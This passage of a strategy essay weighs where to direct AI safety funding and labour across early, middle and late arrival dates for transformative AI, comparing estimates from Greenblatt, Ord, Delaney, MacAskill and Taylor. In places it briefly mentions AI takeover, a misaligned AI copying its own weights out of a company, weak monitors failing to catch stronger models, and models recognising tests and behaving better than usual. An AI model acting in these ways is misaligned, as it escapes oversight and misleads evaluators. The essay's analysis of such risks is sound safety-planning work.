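Logarithmic returns also behave strangely near zero, where the first unit of work on an untouched period has infinite value. Taken literally, this means someone must work on every period with any weight, including the year 2300, but that conclusion comes entirely from the formula. The first researcher on a neglected problem may be very valuable, but could also need a year to define the problem.

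### When returns increase

Spreading money thinly can waste all of it if each unit of effort makes the next one more valuable. Suppose a secure facility for testing AI systems would help if transformative AI arrives early, a new training institute would help if it arrives late, and each costs $8 million before it produces anything. A funder that splits $10 million equally between them would get nothing from either.

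Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes other ways this can happen. Teams learn from experience, so their later work may be better. Some measures become more useful as more people adopt them. For example, a safety standard that binds every AI company may be far more than twice as valuable as one that binds half of them. Feng thinks most real returns are S-shaped, with little benefit at first, then a steep rise, then a levelling off. Feng's detailed examples are solar power and meat alternatives, and it is less clear how much of AI safety follows the same curve.

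*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* gives a more general reason for doubt. In a competitive market, a firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until its returns start to diminish. Charities have no equally reliable mechanism. Donors may not notice that a larger organisation would do more good per dollar, so a research group could stay too small for years.

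A commenter replied that research shows diminishing returns across many fields. The post's author objected that the evidence concerns percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors. Whether returns have diminished therefore depends on which measure matters. For AI safety, that measure is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which cannot exceed 100%, so returns must eventually diminish, but they could still increase over the range in which a particular funder operates.

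The discussion also raised voting as an example of an all-or-nothing threshold. If a bill needs 51 votes and everyone knows how each legislator will vote, only persuading the 51st supporter changes the result. The argument for logarithmic returns also starts from an all-or-nothing threshold, but one whose location people know much less about. In both cases, the value of the next unit of effort is the chance that it crosses the threshold. If the threshold could be almost anywhere over several orders of magnitude, that chance falls steadily as effort grows. If people know that it lies between 45 and 55 votes, the chance is close to zero at first and then rises sharply.

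Work that researchers must do in sequence has a similar effect. Suppose a safety method needs four two-year stages and is useless until the last is complete. Paying for the first two stages of two such methods produces nothing, while paying for all four stages of one might produce something. Extra money may not shorten the stages. Such a programme is too slow if transformative AI arrives early, however large the budget, and needs a funder willing to keep paying if it arrives late.

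Increasing returns are a good reason to fund fewer projects properly, but a weaker reason to bet on one arrival date. A funder with $20 million could pay for both the testing facility and the training institute in full. Minimum project sizes matter most when a budget covers only one or two projects, and much less for the field as a whole, which can support many projects in each period.

### Recent estimates of what safety spending achieves

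Economists have recently estimated the returns to AI safety spending, but they have had to assume the most important numbers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) divides the risk into a part that spending cannot remove and a part that shrinks exponentially with spending. In its baseline, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and spending the same amount again would remove half of what was left. The marginal value of spending therefore halves with each additional year's GDP spent, rather than with each doubling of total spending, and the first dollar has a large but finite value.

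Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of his scenarios. This result depends on how effective the spending is, which he did not measure. He assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000), a post about Jones's paper, pointed out this gap and added that returns could be negative. Many people who work on AI risk think that others in the field are making it worse. The commenter feared that a government spending $100 billion a year on the problem might leave the world less safe than if the government had spent nothing. In Jones's formula, more money never increases the risk.

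Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during a rapid 18-month advance. Customers lose, on average, about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Gan describes these results as a conditional scenario based on judgements about risk, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They concern computing power inside one company during the final months, so they are weak evidence about whether the next grant to an outside research group is worth half as much as the last.

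A funder can roughly estimate that from its own applications by comparing the weakest grants it made this year for early arrival with those it would add if total funding for such work doubled. If the extra grants looked only 10% worse, the weights in the example would favour putting more money into early arrival. If the extra grants looked half as good, they would favour starting with middle arrival.

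## Does effort achieve more if AI arrives early, in the middle or late?

In his reply to Ord's essay on AI timelines, Greenblatt agrees with many of its points but concludes that most people should focus on early arrival. He thinks early arrival is quite likely, but he also claims that a unit of effort achieves more if AI arrives soon, however likely that is. Ord accepts part of this claim. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor accept it for some kinds of work and reject it for others.

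### Why effort might achieve more early

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the people preparing for it will be those already doing so, but if it arrives in 2040, many more will have joined them. As Levin summarises Greenblatt's reasoning in Multiplier, world leaders and many others will probably have turned to the problem by then, and existing projects will have had longer to produce results. Delaney adds that few people yet take seriously a near-term intelligence explosion (a burst of rapid progress once AI does the work of improving AI), so those who do have unusual influence.

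Plans for early arrival can also be more specific. Someone preparing for 2028 can name the likely companies, the training methods and most of the politicians, whereas the AI of 2040 may be a kind that nobody has invented yet, built by a company that does not exist. Greenblatt thinks people also reason better about concrete, nearby situations than about distant ones. That seems plausible, but he offers no evidence of how much it matters.

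His remaining reason is that early arrival is more dangerous, and he thinks most work achieves more when there is more risk to reduce. Delaney makes the related point that, for people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from unusually early arrival. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, 30% in the middle period and 40% late, and the chance of an AI takeover in each case is 40%, 10% and 5% respectively. The overall risk is then 17%, and early arrival accounts for 12 of those 17 percentage points. Half of the risk comes from arrival before about the 21st percentile of arrival dates, close to the 20th percentile that Delaney gives as an example.

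The order of work also matters, because a team that prepares for early arrival can turn to later arrival if AI doesn't come, but a team that prepares for later arrival can't go back if AI comes early. Imagine 100 researchers who think AI will arrive in either 4 years or 14, with equal probability. If all of them prepare for the earlier date, they put in 400 researcher-years before it. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they still have 1,000 researcher-years to prepare for the later date. With logarithmic returns and otherwise equal leverage, none of them should start preparing for the later date now.

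The example assumes that work for the later date can be postponed, but Delaney notes that some of it can't be, because building a community takes years and no amount of later effort will make up for a late start.

### Why effort might achieve more later

Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord estimates that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. He concedes that over three years, quicker options beat most projects of this kind. Such projects benefit from compounding growth, so they are most valuable if there is plenty of time before transformative AI arrives.

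Many people in AI safety are still junior, as Delaney points out, and will have more influence in ten years than in two. Some work also has to happen in a fixed order. An international agreement, for instance, may need years of talks before anyone signs it.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord agreed that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the time when society is least prepared. He still objected to telling everyone to choose quick projects. He said a longer project, such as his book, might lose a fifth or even half of its expected value to the chance of finishing too late, but this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

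The arithmetic is sound, since half of ten times the impact is five times. But it only helps people who have a project with that tenfold advantage. Ord's examples, such as founding a research field or rising to a senior government post, succeed spectacularly for a few people and fail for many others, so the tenfold advantage has to be an average that includes the failures.

Ord also expects people to think of better plans if they have more time. He told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union worked out that they could prove they were reducing their bomber fleets by sawing planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He said many people who dismiss the idea of verifying a US–China agreement on AI have thought about it for less than a day.

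Political changes could make later work more or less effective. Delaney reasons that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety rules, work that matures under a later government may be more viable. Ord thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that national or international projects become more likely to displace companies at the frontier as time passes. But he warns that safety advocates may have lost their credibility by 2035 if they spent a decade predicting a transformation that did not come. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

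Delaney lists four reasons to favour shorter timelines and five to favour longer ones. He judges the first group a bit stronger, so he tentatively proposes the 30th-percentile rule. That percentile falls around spring 2029 in Greenblatt's forecasts, as reported by Levin, and around 2033 in Ord's later distribution. Two people who agree entirely about leverage could therefore both follow Delaney's rule and plan for dates about four years apart.

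### When does more danger mean more leverage?

Greenblatt expects effort to achieve more in riskier worlds. Delaney lists an opposing consideration, which he calls "playing to your outs". The phrase comes from card games, where a player who is losing badly should play as if the one card that could save them is about to come. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may believe that humanity survives mainly if AI arrives late, and so may do best to prepare for a late arrival.

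Both views can follow from the same model, the logistic success curve. It assumes that each unit of effort multiplies the *odds* of success by a fixed amount, so effort raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. Suppose a project improves the odds of avoiding a takeover by 10%. If the chance was 50%, it rises to 52.4%. If it was 90%, it rises by only 0.8 points, because little risk was left to remove. If it was 5%, it rises by about half a point, because the odds are still very low after a 10% improvement.

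Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover if AI arrives early and a 90% chance if it arrives late should expect the project to achieve about three times as much in the early case. A pessimist who puts those chances at 5% and 40% should instead expect it to achieve almost five times as much in the late case.

Nobody has measured whether safety work changes the odds in this way. Even the pessimist has a reason to pay attention to the next few years, because any work to persuade governments to delay AI from the early period to the late one has to happen soon. If that succeeded, the pessimist's chance of a good outcome would rise from 5% to 40%, a far larger gain than any ordinary project could achieve.

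### Two ways to improve the future

The arguments above concern only the risk of takeover. In the Forethought note cited earlier for its comparison of 2027 and 2035, MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if humans kept control. They score the future from 0, a future in which AI has taken over, to 1, the best future humanity could achieve. The expected value is then *P* × *K*, where *P* is the chance of avoiding a takeover and *K* is the average value of the future if humans avoid one.

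People can therefore help by raising *P*, which MacAskill and Taylor call takeover impact, or by raising *K*, which they call trajectory impact. Suppose *P* is 0.7 and *K* is 0.2. Raising *P* by 0.01 adds only 0.002 to the expected value, because the future that survival leads to is worth only 0.2. Raising *K* by 0.01 adds 0.007. Trajectory work would include preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI and helping societies reason well about what they want.

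The note compares three dates by which AI research might become fully automated:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Better software drives rapid progress, governments have made few preparations, and no binding international agreement exists. People in AI safety are fairly rich from investments in AI companies but have no time to spend most of the money well.
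- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. AI at least as good as today's has had a decade to spread through the economy, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower still, which may leave time to put large numbers of human-level AI workers onto safety problems.

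### How good would the future be without a takeover?

To estimate *K* for each date, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that humanity reaches such a future only if it meets several conditions. It must prevent any group of fewer than 20 people from ending up in control of almost all the world's resources, and avoid other catastrophes, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, that would ruin the long-term future. Enough people must start with values that would lead somewhere good after careful reflection. People must then avoid fixing their values too early or falling for corrupting ideas, and must strike bargains with those who want something different.

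Each researcher estimated the chance of passing each test, given that humanity had avoided a takeover and passed the tests above it. Multiplying these chances gives *K*.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
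| Having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Stated value of the future (*K*)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

MacAskill's totals are much lower mainly because he takes seriously the possibility that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. Both researchers still rate the 2035 future highest.

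The top row shows how a middle date can come out best. Taylor considers the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and a 22% risk that a coup then concentrates power, which together contribute about 19 percentage points of risk. China has a 10% chance of the lead and a 50% risk of concentrated power, which adds 5 points. For 2035, the American contribution falls to about 6 points because slower progress makes coups harder, while the Chinese contribution rises to 15, so the total drops from about 24 points to about 21. For 2045, the Chinese contribution alone is 25 points.

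Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the stated 0.14. Her 2035 future is therefore about 75% more valuable than her 2045 future, not 93% as Forethought says. The order of the three dates stays the same.

A larger problem is that nearly all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the estimates about values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If the dates differed only in the risks of power concentration and other catastrophes, the 2035 future would be just 4% better by Taylor's numbers and 6% better by MacAskill's, even though both name the risk of extreme power concentration as the main thing that lowers the value of the 2027 future. Some of the difference in the values and reflection estimates does come from milder concentration of power, for example in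 the hands of 100 people instead of 20.

### How much more must early work achieve?

The 2035 total is 1.29 times the 2027 total for Taylor and about 1.54 times for MacAskill. Work against takeover therefore has higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if its reduction in risk is more than 29% (Taylor) or about 54% (MacAskill) larger there than in the 2035 scenario.

That threshold is fairly low if Greenblatt is right about neglectedness and aim. In Multiplier, Levin roughly estimates that work before 2029 is three times as valuable as work in the following eight years, for reasons that do not include the value of the future. Correcting for that value by dividing 3 by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves a multiplier of about 2.3 or 1.9. The correction is worth making, but it would not change the answer for anyone who already found the case for early work convincing. It matters more to someone whose multiplier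 was 1.5 or less.

Forethought's conclusions depend on what a person can contribute. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should focus on the shorter scenario, because their work to prevent AI takeover is probably valuable enough to justify it. They think funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. If AI research becomes automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and it seems difficult to find projects that could use tens of billions of dollars well in the time left. A slower transition would also make money more useful, because a funder might be able to pay for thousands of equally skilled AI systems to do research, without having to recruit or train them.

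This is closer to Greenblatt's position than it first appears. He advises most people to focus on early arrival, but specifies in a footnote that he means at least most of the *labour*, weighted by its quality, and doesn't mention money.

### Improving a future without takeover

For work on trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for arrival dates around 2045. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they expect a takeover to be less likely if transformative AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing one and relevant sciences will have advanced further. Slower improvement in AI would also help, because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. If each new system is vastly more capable than the last, the weaker system may not detect what the stronger one is doing.

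They take seriously the objection that early arrival could be safer in one respect than its speed suggests, because AI that arrives early is especially likely to resemble today's systems. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values. Systems that learned only by winning strategy games would probably be much harder to make safe.

The recommendation also depends on trajectory work being roughly as effective later as it is now, and MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether it will be. Researchers have analysed some of the relevant dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years, so they might find much better things to do in another decade. On the other hand, many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. They would have less access to a government project, and even less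 to a Chinese one.

Losing that access could easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. Trajectory work is then worth about 1.3 times as much in the late case, if it is equally effective. But if people lose more than 22% of their ability to improve the future in the late case, early work is worth more. If a Chinese state project replaced American companies, the loss would probably be much larger.

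Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of all work may need to go to improving the future beyond survival, and that such work may have more leverage later. He currently accepts neither premise but is very uncertain about both.

MacAskill and Taylor are no more confident in their own estimate, which they think could easily have ranked the future after early AI arrival as the most valuable. They first expected the future to be more valuable the later AI arrived, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds partly after considering how China's chances would grow. They do stand by the method in their Forethought note, which is to multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future it protects.

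### The premises that decide the matter

The neglectedness argument and the growth argument both start from the fact that more people will work on AI safety in future, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they are about different people. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But with logarithmic returns, what a group achieves depends on its *share* of the total effort.

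Suppose the community does 20% of the work now and grows sixfold. If everyone else's effort grows tenfold over the same period, the community's share falls to 13% and its work achieves about 37% less than it does now. If everyone else's effort only triples, the community's share rises to 33% and its work achieves about 80% more. Greenblatt's argument holds only if outside effort grows faster than the community does. That seems likely if governments become seriously worried, but much less likely if AI disappoints for several years and people lose interest.

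The level of takeover risk probably matters even more, because it affects both kinds of work. The table below applies the logistic curve to takeover work and the chance of survival to trajectory work. It leaves out neglectedness, access and differences in the value of the future.

| Chance of avoiding takeover (early, late) | Work against takeover achieves more | Work on trajectory achieves more |
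|---|---|---|
| 90%, 98% | Early, by 4.6 times | Late, by 1.1 times |
| 50%, 90% | Early, by 2.9 times | Late, by 1.8 times |
| 5%, 40% | Late, by 4.9 times | Late, by 8 times |

For work against takeover, an optimist and a person who sees early arrival as a coin toss should both favour early arrival, by a margin far larger than the 29% or 54% that MacAskill and Taylor require. For the pessimist, the value of the future hardly matters to the choice, because both kinds of work already favour late arrival. Neglectedness and better-aimed plans could still lead the pessimist to favour early arrival if together they made early work against takeover more than about five times as valuable. Levin's rough multipliers in Multiplier would be enough, since they make work before 2029 nine times as valuable as work after 2036.

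## Which work is useful whenever AI arrives?

A funder that cannot settle the argument over leverage can look for robust work. A project is probably robust if it meets three conditions:

- It has some effect within a year or two of starting.
- Its effect lasts or grows if AI arrives late.
- It does no serious harm, whether AI arrives early or late.

A study of one current model may help within months, but it will probably be useless if AI arrives in 2040, because nobody will be running that model by then. People forget the condition about harm most easily, because they tend to judge emergency measures only by how they would work in the emergency.

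A project can meet all three conditions and still be a poor use of money. For example, a newsletter might do a little good every year for decades and harm nobody, but cost more than it is worth.

### US government policy

Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, while policy in China and mid-sized countries matters more if AI comes later. But in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2022) was 70% confident that national policy would have no strong positive effect if human-level AI arrived before 2030, because advocates usually need years to change the law.

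Governments have since moved faster than Campos expected. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would test leading models before their release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes as a sharp reversal of its hands-off policy. A federal order followed on 2 June. But according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the review is voluntary and applies to models with strong hacking abilities. Campos's idea of a strong policy was something like forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training, so he has not clearly been wrong about the strength of policy so far.

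Over ten years, policy's main advantage is that it tends to stay in place. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff, tracked more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Luck largely decides such close votes, so the approved and rejected policies should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

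AI policy may not last as long. Freitas-Groff found less persistence when an issue was likely to attract more interest after the vote, as AI probably will. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so winning early there made less difference. Transformative AI could also make a rule irrelevant even if nobody repealed it.

A commenter on his post pointed out that bad policies persist too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the possible example of US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which make more sense if AI arrives soon. By 2035, Chinese firms would have had 13 years to build their own chip industry, and the controls might have helped China get ahead. A law requiring every developer to report accidents carries less of this risk, because its value depends less on which country or company is leading.

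### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numerical values that determine what it can do, so anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies' defences against such theft are weak, so they could improve them quickly. In September 2026, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. In December, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. That may stop criminals, but probably not a skilled team working for a foreign government.

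The highest level takes much longer to reach. It should plausibly stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. This requires companies to plan special buildings years ahead and persuade chip makers to add protections at the design stage. The task force behind the standard predicts, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path companies will probably not reach this level before AI research is automated. Someone who expects automation in 2027 should therefore concentrate on simpler measures, such as limiting which employees can access the weights.

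Security loses value if rivals can get the same abilities another way. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, Chinese companies are training their own models on the outputs of American ones. RAND says research ideas are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. *After Mythos*, by the policy think tank IAPS, puts Chinese AI only seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so protecting any one model may preserve a lead of only months.

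A misaligned AI might also try to copy its own weights out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against that to overlap substantially with the defences against spies, so security work would still be useful for this purpose even if China caught up completely.

### Independent evaluation of models

Outside evaluators can find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard within weeks, while the developer still has time to fix it. But they have little time to spare, because the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World. A 30-day review would take about 60% of that time, and a three-month study would usually end after the next model was out.

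Experienced evaluators, legal rights of access and agreed procedures should still be valuable in ten years, when today's tests will be of little use. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions of how much of a model an evaluator may see, from its answers alone to its internal workings. Evaluators could apply such definitions to kinds of AI that nobody has built yet.

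Evaluation loses value if companies can ignore the results, or if a model recognises a test and behaves better than it normally would. In those cases it may do harm by giving false reassurance. Tight security can also keep evaluators out. RUSI says that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, so a funder supporting both security and evaluation should pay for secure ways to give outside evaluators access.

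### Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the National Law Review. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Cal OES, in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also asks for confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. These summaries matter if transformative AI arrives early, because the most dangerous system may never be sold.

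A single incident report or whistleblower could prompt officials to act within days, but an archive of reports becomes useful more slowly. ObjectSecurity notes that from 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. Officials would have only two or three of these summaries by the end of 2029, but by 2037 they could compare a decade of incidents and see which safeguards kept failing.

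The archive is useful only if small failures come before large ones. Ord warned in his interview with Wiblin that if AI advanced very suddenly, packing five years' progress into one, there might be none of the smaller accidents that would otherwise push governments to regulate. Reporting would also lose value if companies concealed incidents, or if the leading project moved to China or into a secret government programme. The text of the Act published by Sidley exempts the reports from California's public records law, so outsiders learn little about individual cases even when reporting works.

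### Training and keeping skilled staff

Whether training meets the first condition depends on its length. Yoav Tzfati, a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, co-wrote the security standard by Thiergart and colleagues. This example shows that trainees can contribute to urgent work, though not what the average fellow achieves. A doctorate is less likely to help by 2028 unless the student does useful research along the way.

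Keeping an experienced researcher in the field has an immediate effect. Campos guessed that over five years, a senior researcher who starts to care about AI safety is at least ten times as valuable as a junior one, though much harder to persuade. If AI arrives late, junior researchers will have had time to become senior and train others.

The investment loses value if people leave, or if they learn only techniques that suit today's models. It could do harm if many of them end up making AI more capable. A programme can check for these problems by following its graduates for several years, not just counting how many found jobs.

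### AI tools for safety research and public reasoning

AI tools can help as soon as people start using them. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor expect the trusted models that monitor stronger ones to also help protect critical systems and contribute to safety research. They think wider use of AI could improve government decisions before transformative AI arrives, although AI propaganda could make public debate worse. On balance, they weakly expect wider use to be good.

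There is little evidence that such tools improve people's reasoning. Ord told Wiblin that today's models tend to produce something like a persuasive essay, when pointing out the weaknesses in their own arguments would be more helpful. He added that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding gained by doing it. A tool might therefore speed up research now but leave researchers less able to judge later work.

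Most individual tools will be obsolete within ten years, because better general models will do the same job. The practice of using them well could last, for instance in a ministry that has learned to check AI advice before acting on it. The main danger is that a tool for automating safety experiments may automate other AI research equally well, and so speed up the technology it was supposed to make safer. Tools with a narrow safety use are therefore a better choice.

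### Ratings by arrival period

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a matrix that rates each type of work as high, medium or low for each possible arrival period. The ratings below are subjective estimates of how much leverage work started now would have in each period.

| Work | Early (to end of 2029) | Middle (2030–2036) | Late (after 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government policy | Medium: officials can act within months, but have preferred voluntary measures | High: there is time to pass laws and staff agencies | Medium: laws last, but may suit old technology or miss foreign leaders |
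| Security of weights | High: current defences are weak and simple measures help | High: secure buildings and chips could be ready | Medium: defences last, but rivals may have equal models |
| Independent evaluation | Medium: findings come quickly, but companies may ignore them | High: evaluators could have experience and firm rights of access | High: institutions can adapt, though today's tests will not |
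| Incident reporting and whistleblowing | Medium: one warning could matter, but the archive is small | High: officials can learn from repeated failures | High: a long record exists, if the law still covers the leaders |
| Training and keeping staff | Medium: only short courses and retention pay off in time | High: trainees are experienced | High: they have trained others |
| AI tools | High: they help at once | Medium: good practice lasts longer than the tools | Low to medium: better general models replace most of them |
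| Outreach to schoolchildren | Low: they are still studying | Medium: the oldest are starting work | High: many could be in senior posts |
| Plans tied to today's leading companies | High: these companies probably build the AI | Medium: some may have lost their lead | Low: others may have replaced them |

On these ratings, evaluation, reporting and staff are the safest choices for someone with no idea when AI will arrive. Security is better for someone who thinks early arrival is more likely. AI tools barely qualify, and only if they do not speed up AI development in general.

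The ratings in the late column are the least certain. Someone who expects a Chinese or secret government project to lead by then should lower those for US policy, evaluation and reporting, because all three depend on access to whoever is building the AI.

### Work that depends on one date

A 16-year-old who hears about AI safety in 2027 will probably finish a first degree around 2033. MacAskill and Taylor therefore consider outreach to school and college students much less valuable if AI research becomes automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Supporting candidates for state office has a similar delay, because the candidates need years to rise to more powerful positions.

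Plans that depend on today's leading companies are less useful if transformative AI arrives later. Campos recommended working on companies' internal rules if AI was coming before 2030, because fewer than 15 companies were likely to build it. By 2035, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders.

Such plans can also fail even if the same company keeps its lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's commitments to outside audits but urges it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone who had counted on the company pausing needed a new plan, no matter when transformative AI arrives. By contrast, a team that has learned to audit Anthropic can use the same skills at a competitor.

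Work that suits only one period can still belong in a portfolio. Ord told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important project if it is ten years away.

### Does urgent work carry over?

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer fairly well if AI comes later. He thinks work aimed at late arrival tends to transfer less well if AI comes early. If he is right, robustness across arrival dates is less of a concern for work aimed at early arrival.

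The asymmetry can be large enough to determine which of two projects is better. Suppose one project is worth 10 units if AI arrives early and 60% of that if it arrives late. Another is worth 10 units if AI arrives late but only 10% of that if it arrives early. If early and late arrival have equal weight, the first project is worth 8 units on average and the second 5.5. The second would need to be worth about 14.5 units under late arrival to match the first project's average.

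Greenblatt gives no examples, and his claim is more convincing for people than for what they produce. Suppose a team spends 2027 writing detailed plans for supervising current AI agents. By 2040 the plans will be useless, but the team's members may be among the most experienced people in the field. MacAskill and Taylor similarly say that research on short timelines builds a community that can later turn to other problems. It is harder to adapt a law or a secure building to a new problem.

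Delaney's point about changing course supports Greenblatt, except on slow work such as community building. MacAskill and Taylor likewise warn that postponing all long-term work has drawbacks.

Suppose a funder delays building a community of safety researchers in China by three years. If the community grows by 10–25% a year, the range Forethought reports for effective altruism, it will be roughly 25–49% smaller at every later date than it would have been without the delay. More money later might make up some of the difference, but professors would still need years to train students and win the trust of officials.

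Both sides can therefore be right. When a funder compares two projects that could each start today, transfer often favours the urgent one. But transfer is a poor argument for starting no slow projects, because people who move over from urgent work will not have the years that a slow project needs.

### When urgent work does lasting harm

Greenblatt also expects urgent work to do little harm if AI comes late, though he thinks people doing it should still consider the risk. A sceptical reader replied that Anthropic and other companies argue that powerful AI could come soon, so they should get to the front and make it safe, and then they push the whole frontier forward. Another reader answered that AI companies exist to build advanced AI and would do so even without a good justification.

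It is hard to know what the companies would otherwise have done. But the argument from urgency can have an effect without being their main motive. If it persuades even a few talented people to join a leading developer, AI may arrive somewhat sooner. The harm is greatest if AI would otherwise have arrived late, because slower safety work loses some of the years it depends on.

Campos made a broader case for taking risks. He argued that if time is short, funders should be readier to back an important organisation with good but not ideal founders than to wait a couple of years for better ones. A commenter was extremely worried by such bets and thought they looked good only to people who were far too confident about when transformative AI would arrive. Campos replied that large funders should consider the full range of dates but were still too cautious.

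The commenter's objection is strongest when failure would affect other people's work. A weak organisation that closes after two years has mostly wasted its own money, but one that loses the trust of officials may make them unwilling to work with anyone who comes after it. If early arrival has a weight of 30% and later arrival 70%, a project that does 10 units of good if AI arrives early stops being worthwhile once it would do more than about 4.3 units of harm if AI arrives later.

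Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government. He also advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took another decade to arrive.

Funders and campaigners can reduce some of these risks without slowing down. For example, an emergency law can be written to expire after five years unless legislators renew it. Because policies usually last a long time, this precaution is quite valuable if AI arrives late, and it has almost no downside if AI arrives in 2028.

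## When is a robust plan better than the plan with the highest expected value?

Suppose a funder can afford one of three plans. Plan S funds emergency work that would matter most if AI arrived early. Plan L slowly builds a research community that would matter most if AI arrived late. Plan R funds robust work that would be fairly useful whenever AI arrived. The funder gives early arrival a 30% chance, middle arrival 40% and late arrival 30%.

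| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.9 | 1 | 8 |
| L | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4.3 | 0 | 10 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 | 5 |

S has the highest expected value, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.9, but R is best on the last two columns. Two funders could therefore agree on every payoff and probability and still choose different plans.

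### Three ways to choose

The philosopher John Broome would choose S. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), he accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle the probabilities. He still advises policymakers to make their best guess and maximise expected value, because he considers the theory behind it very well founded.

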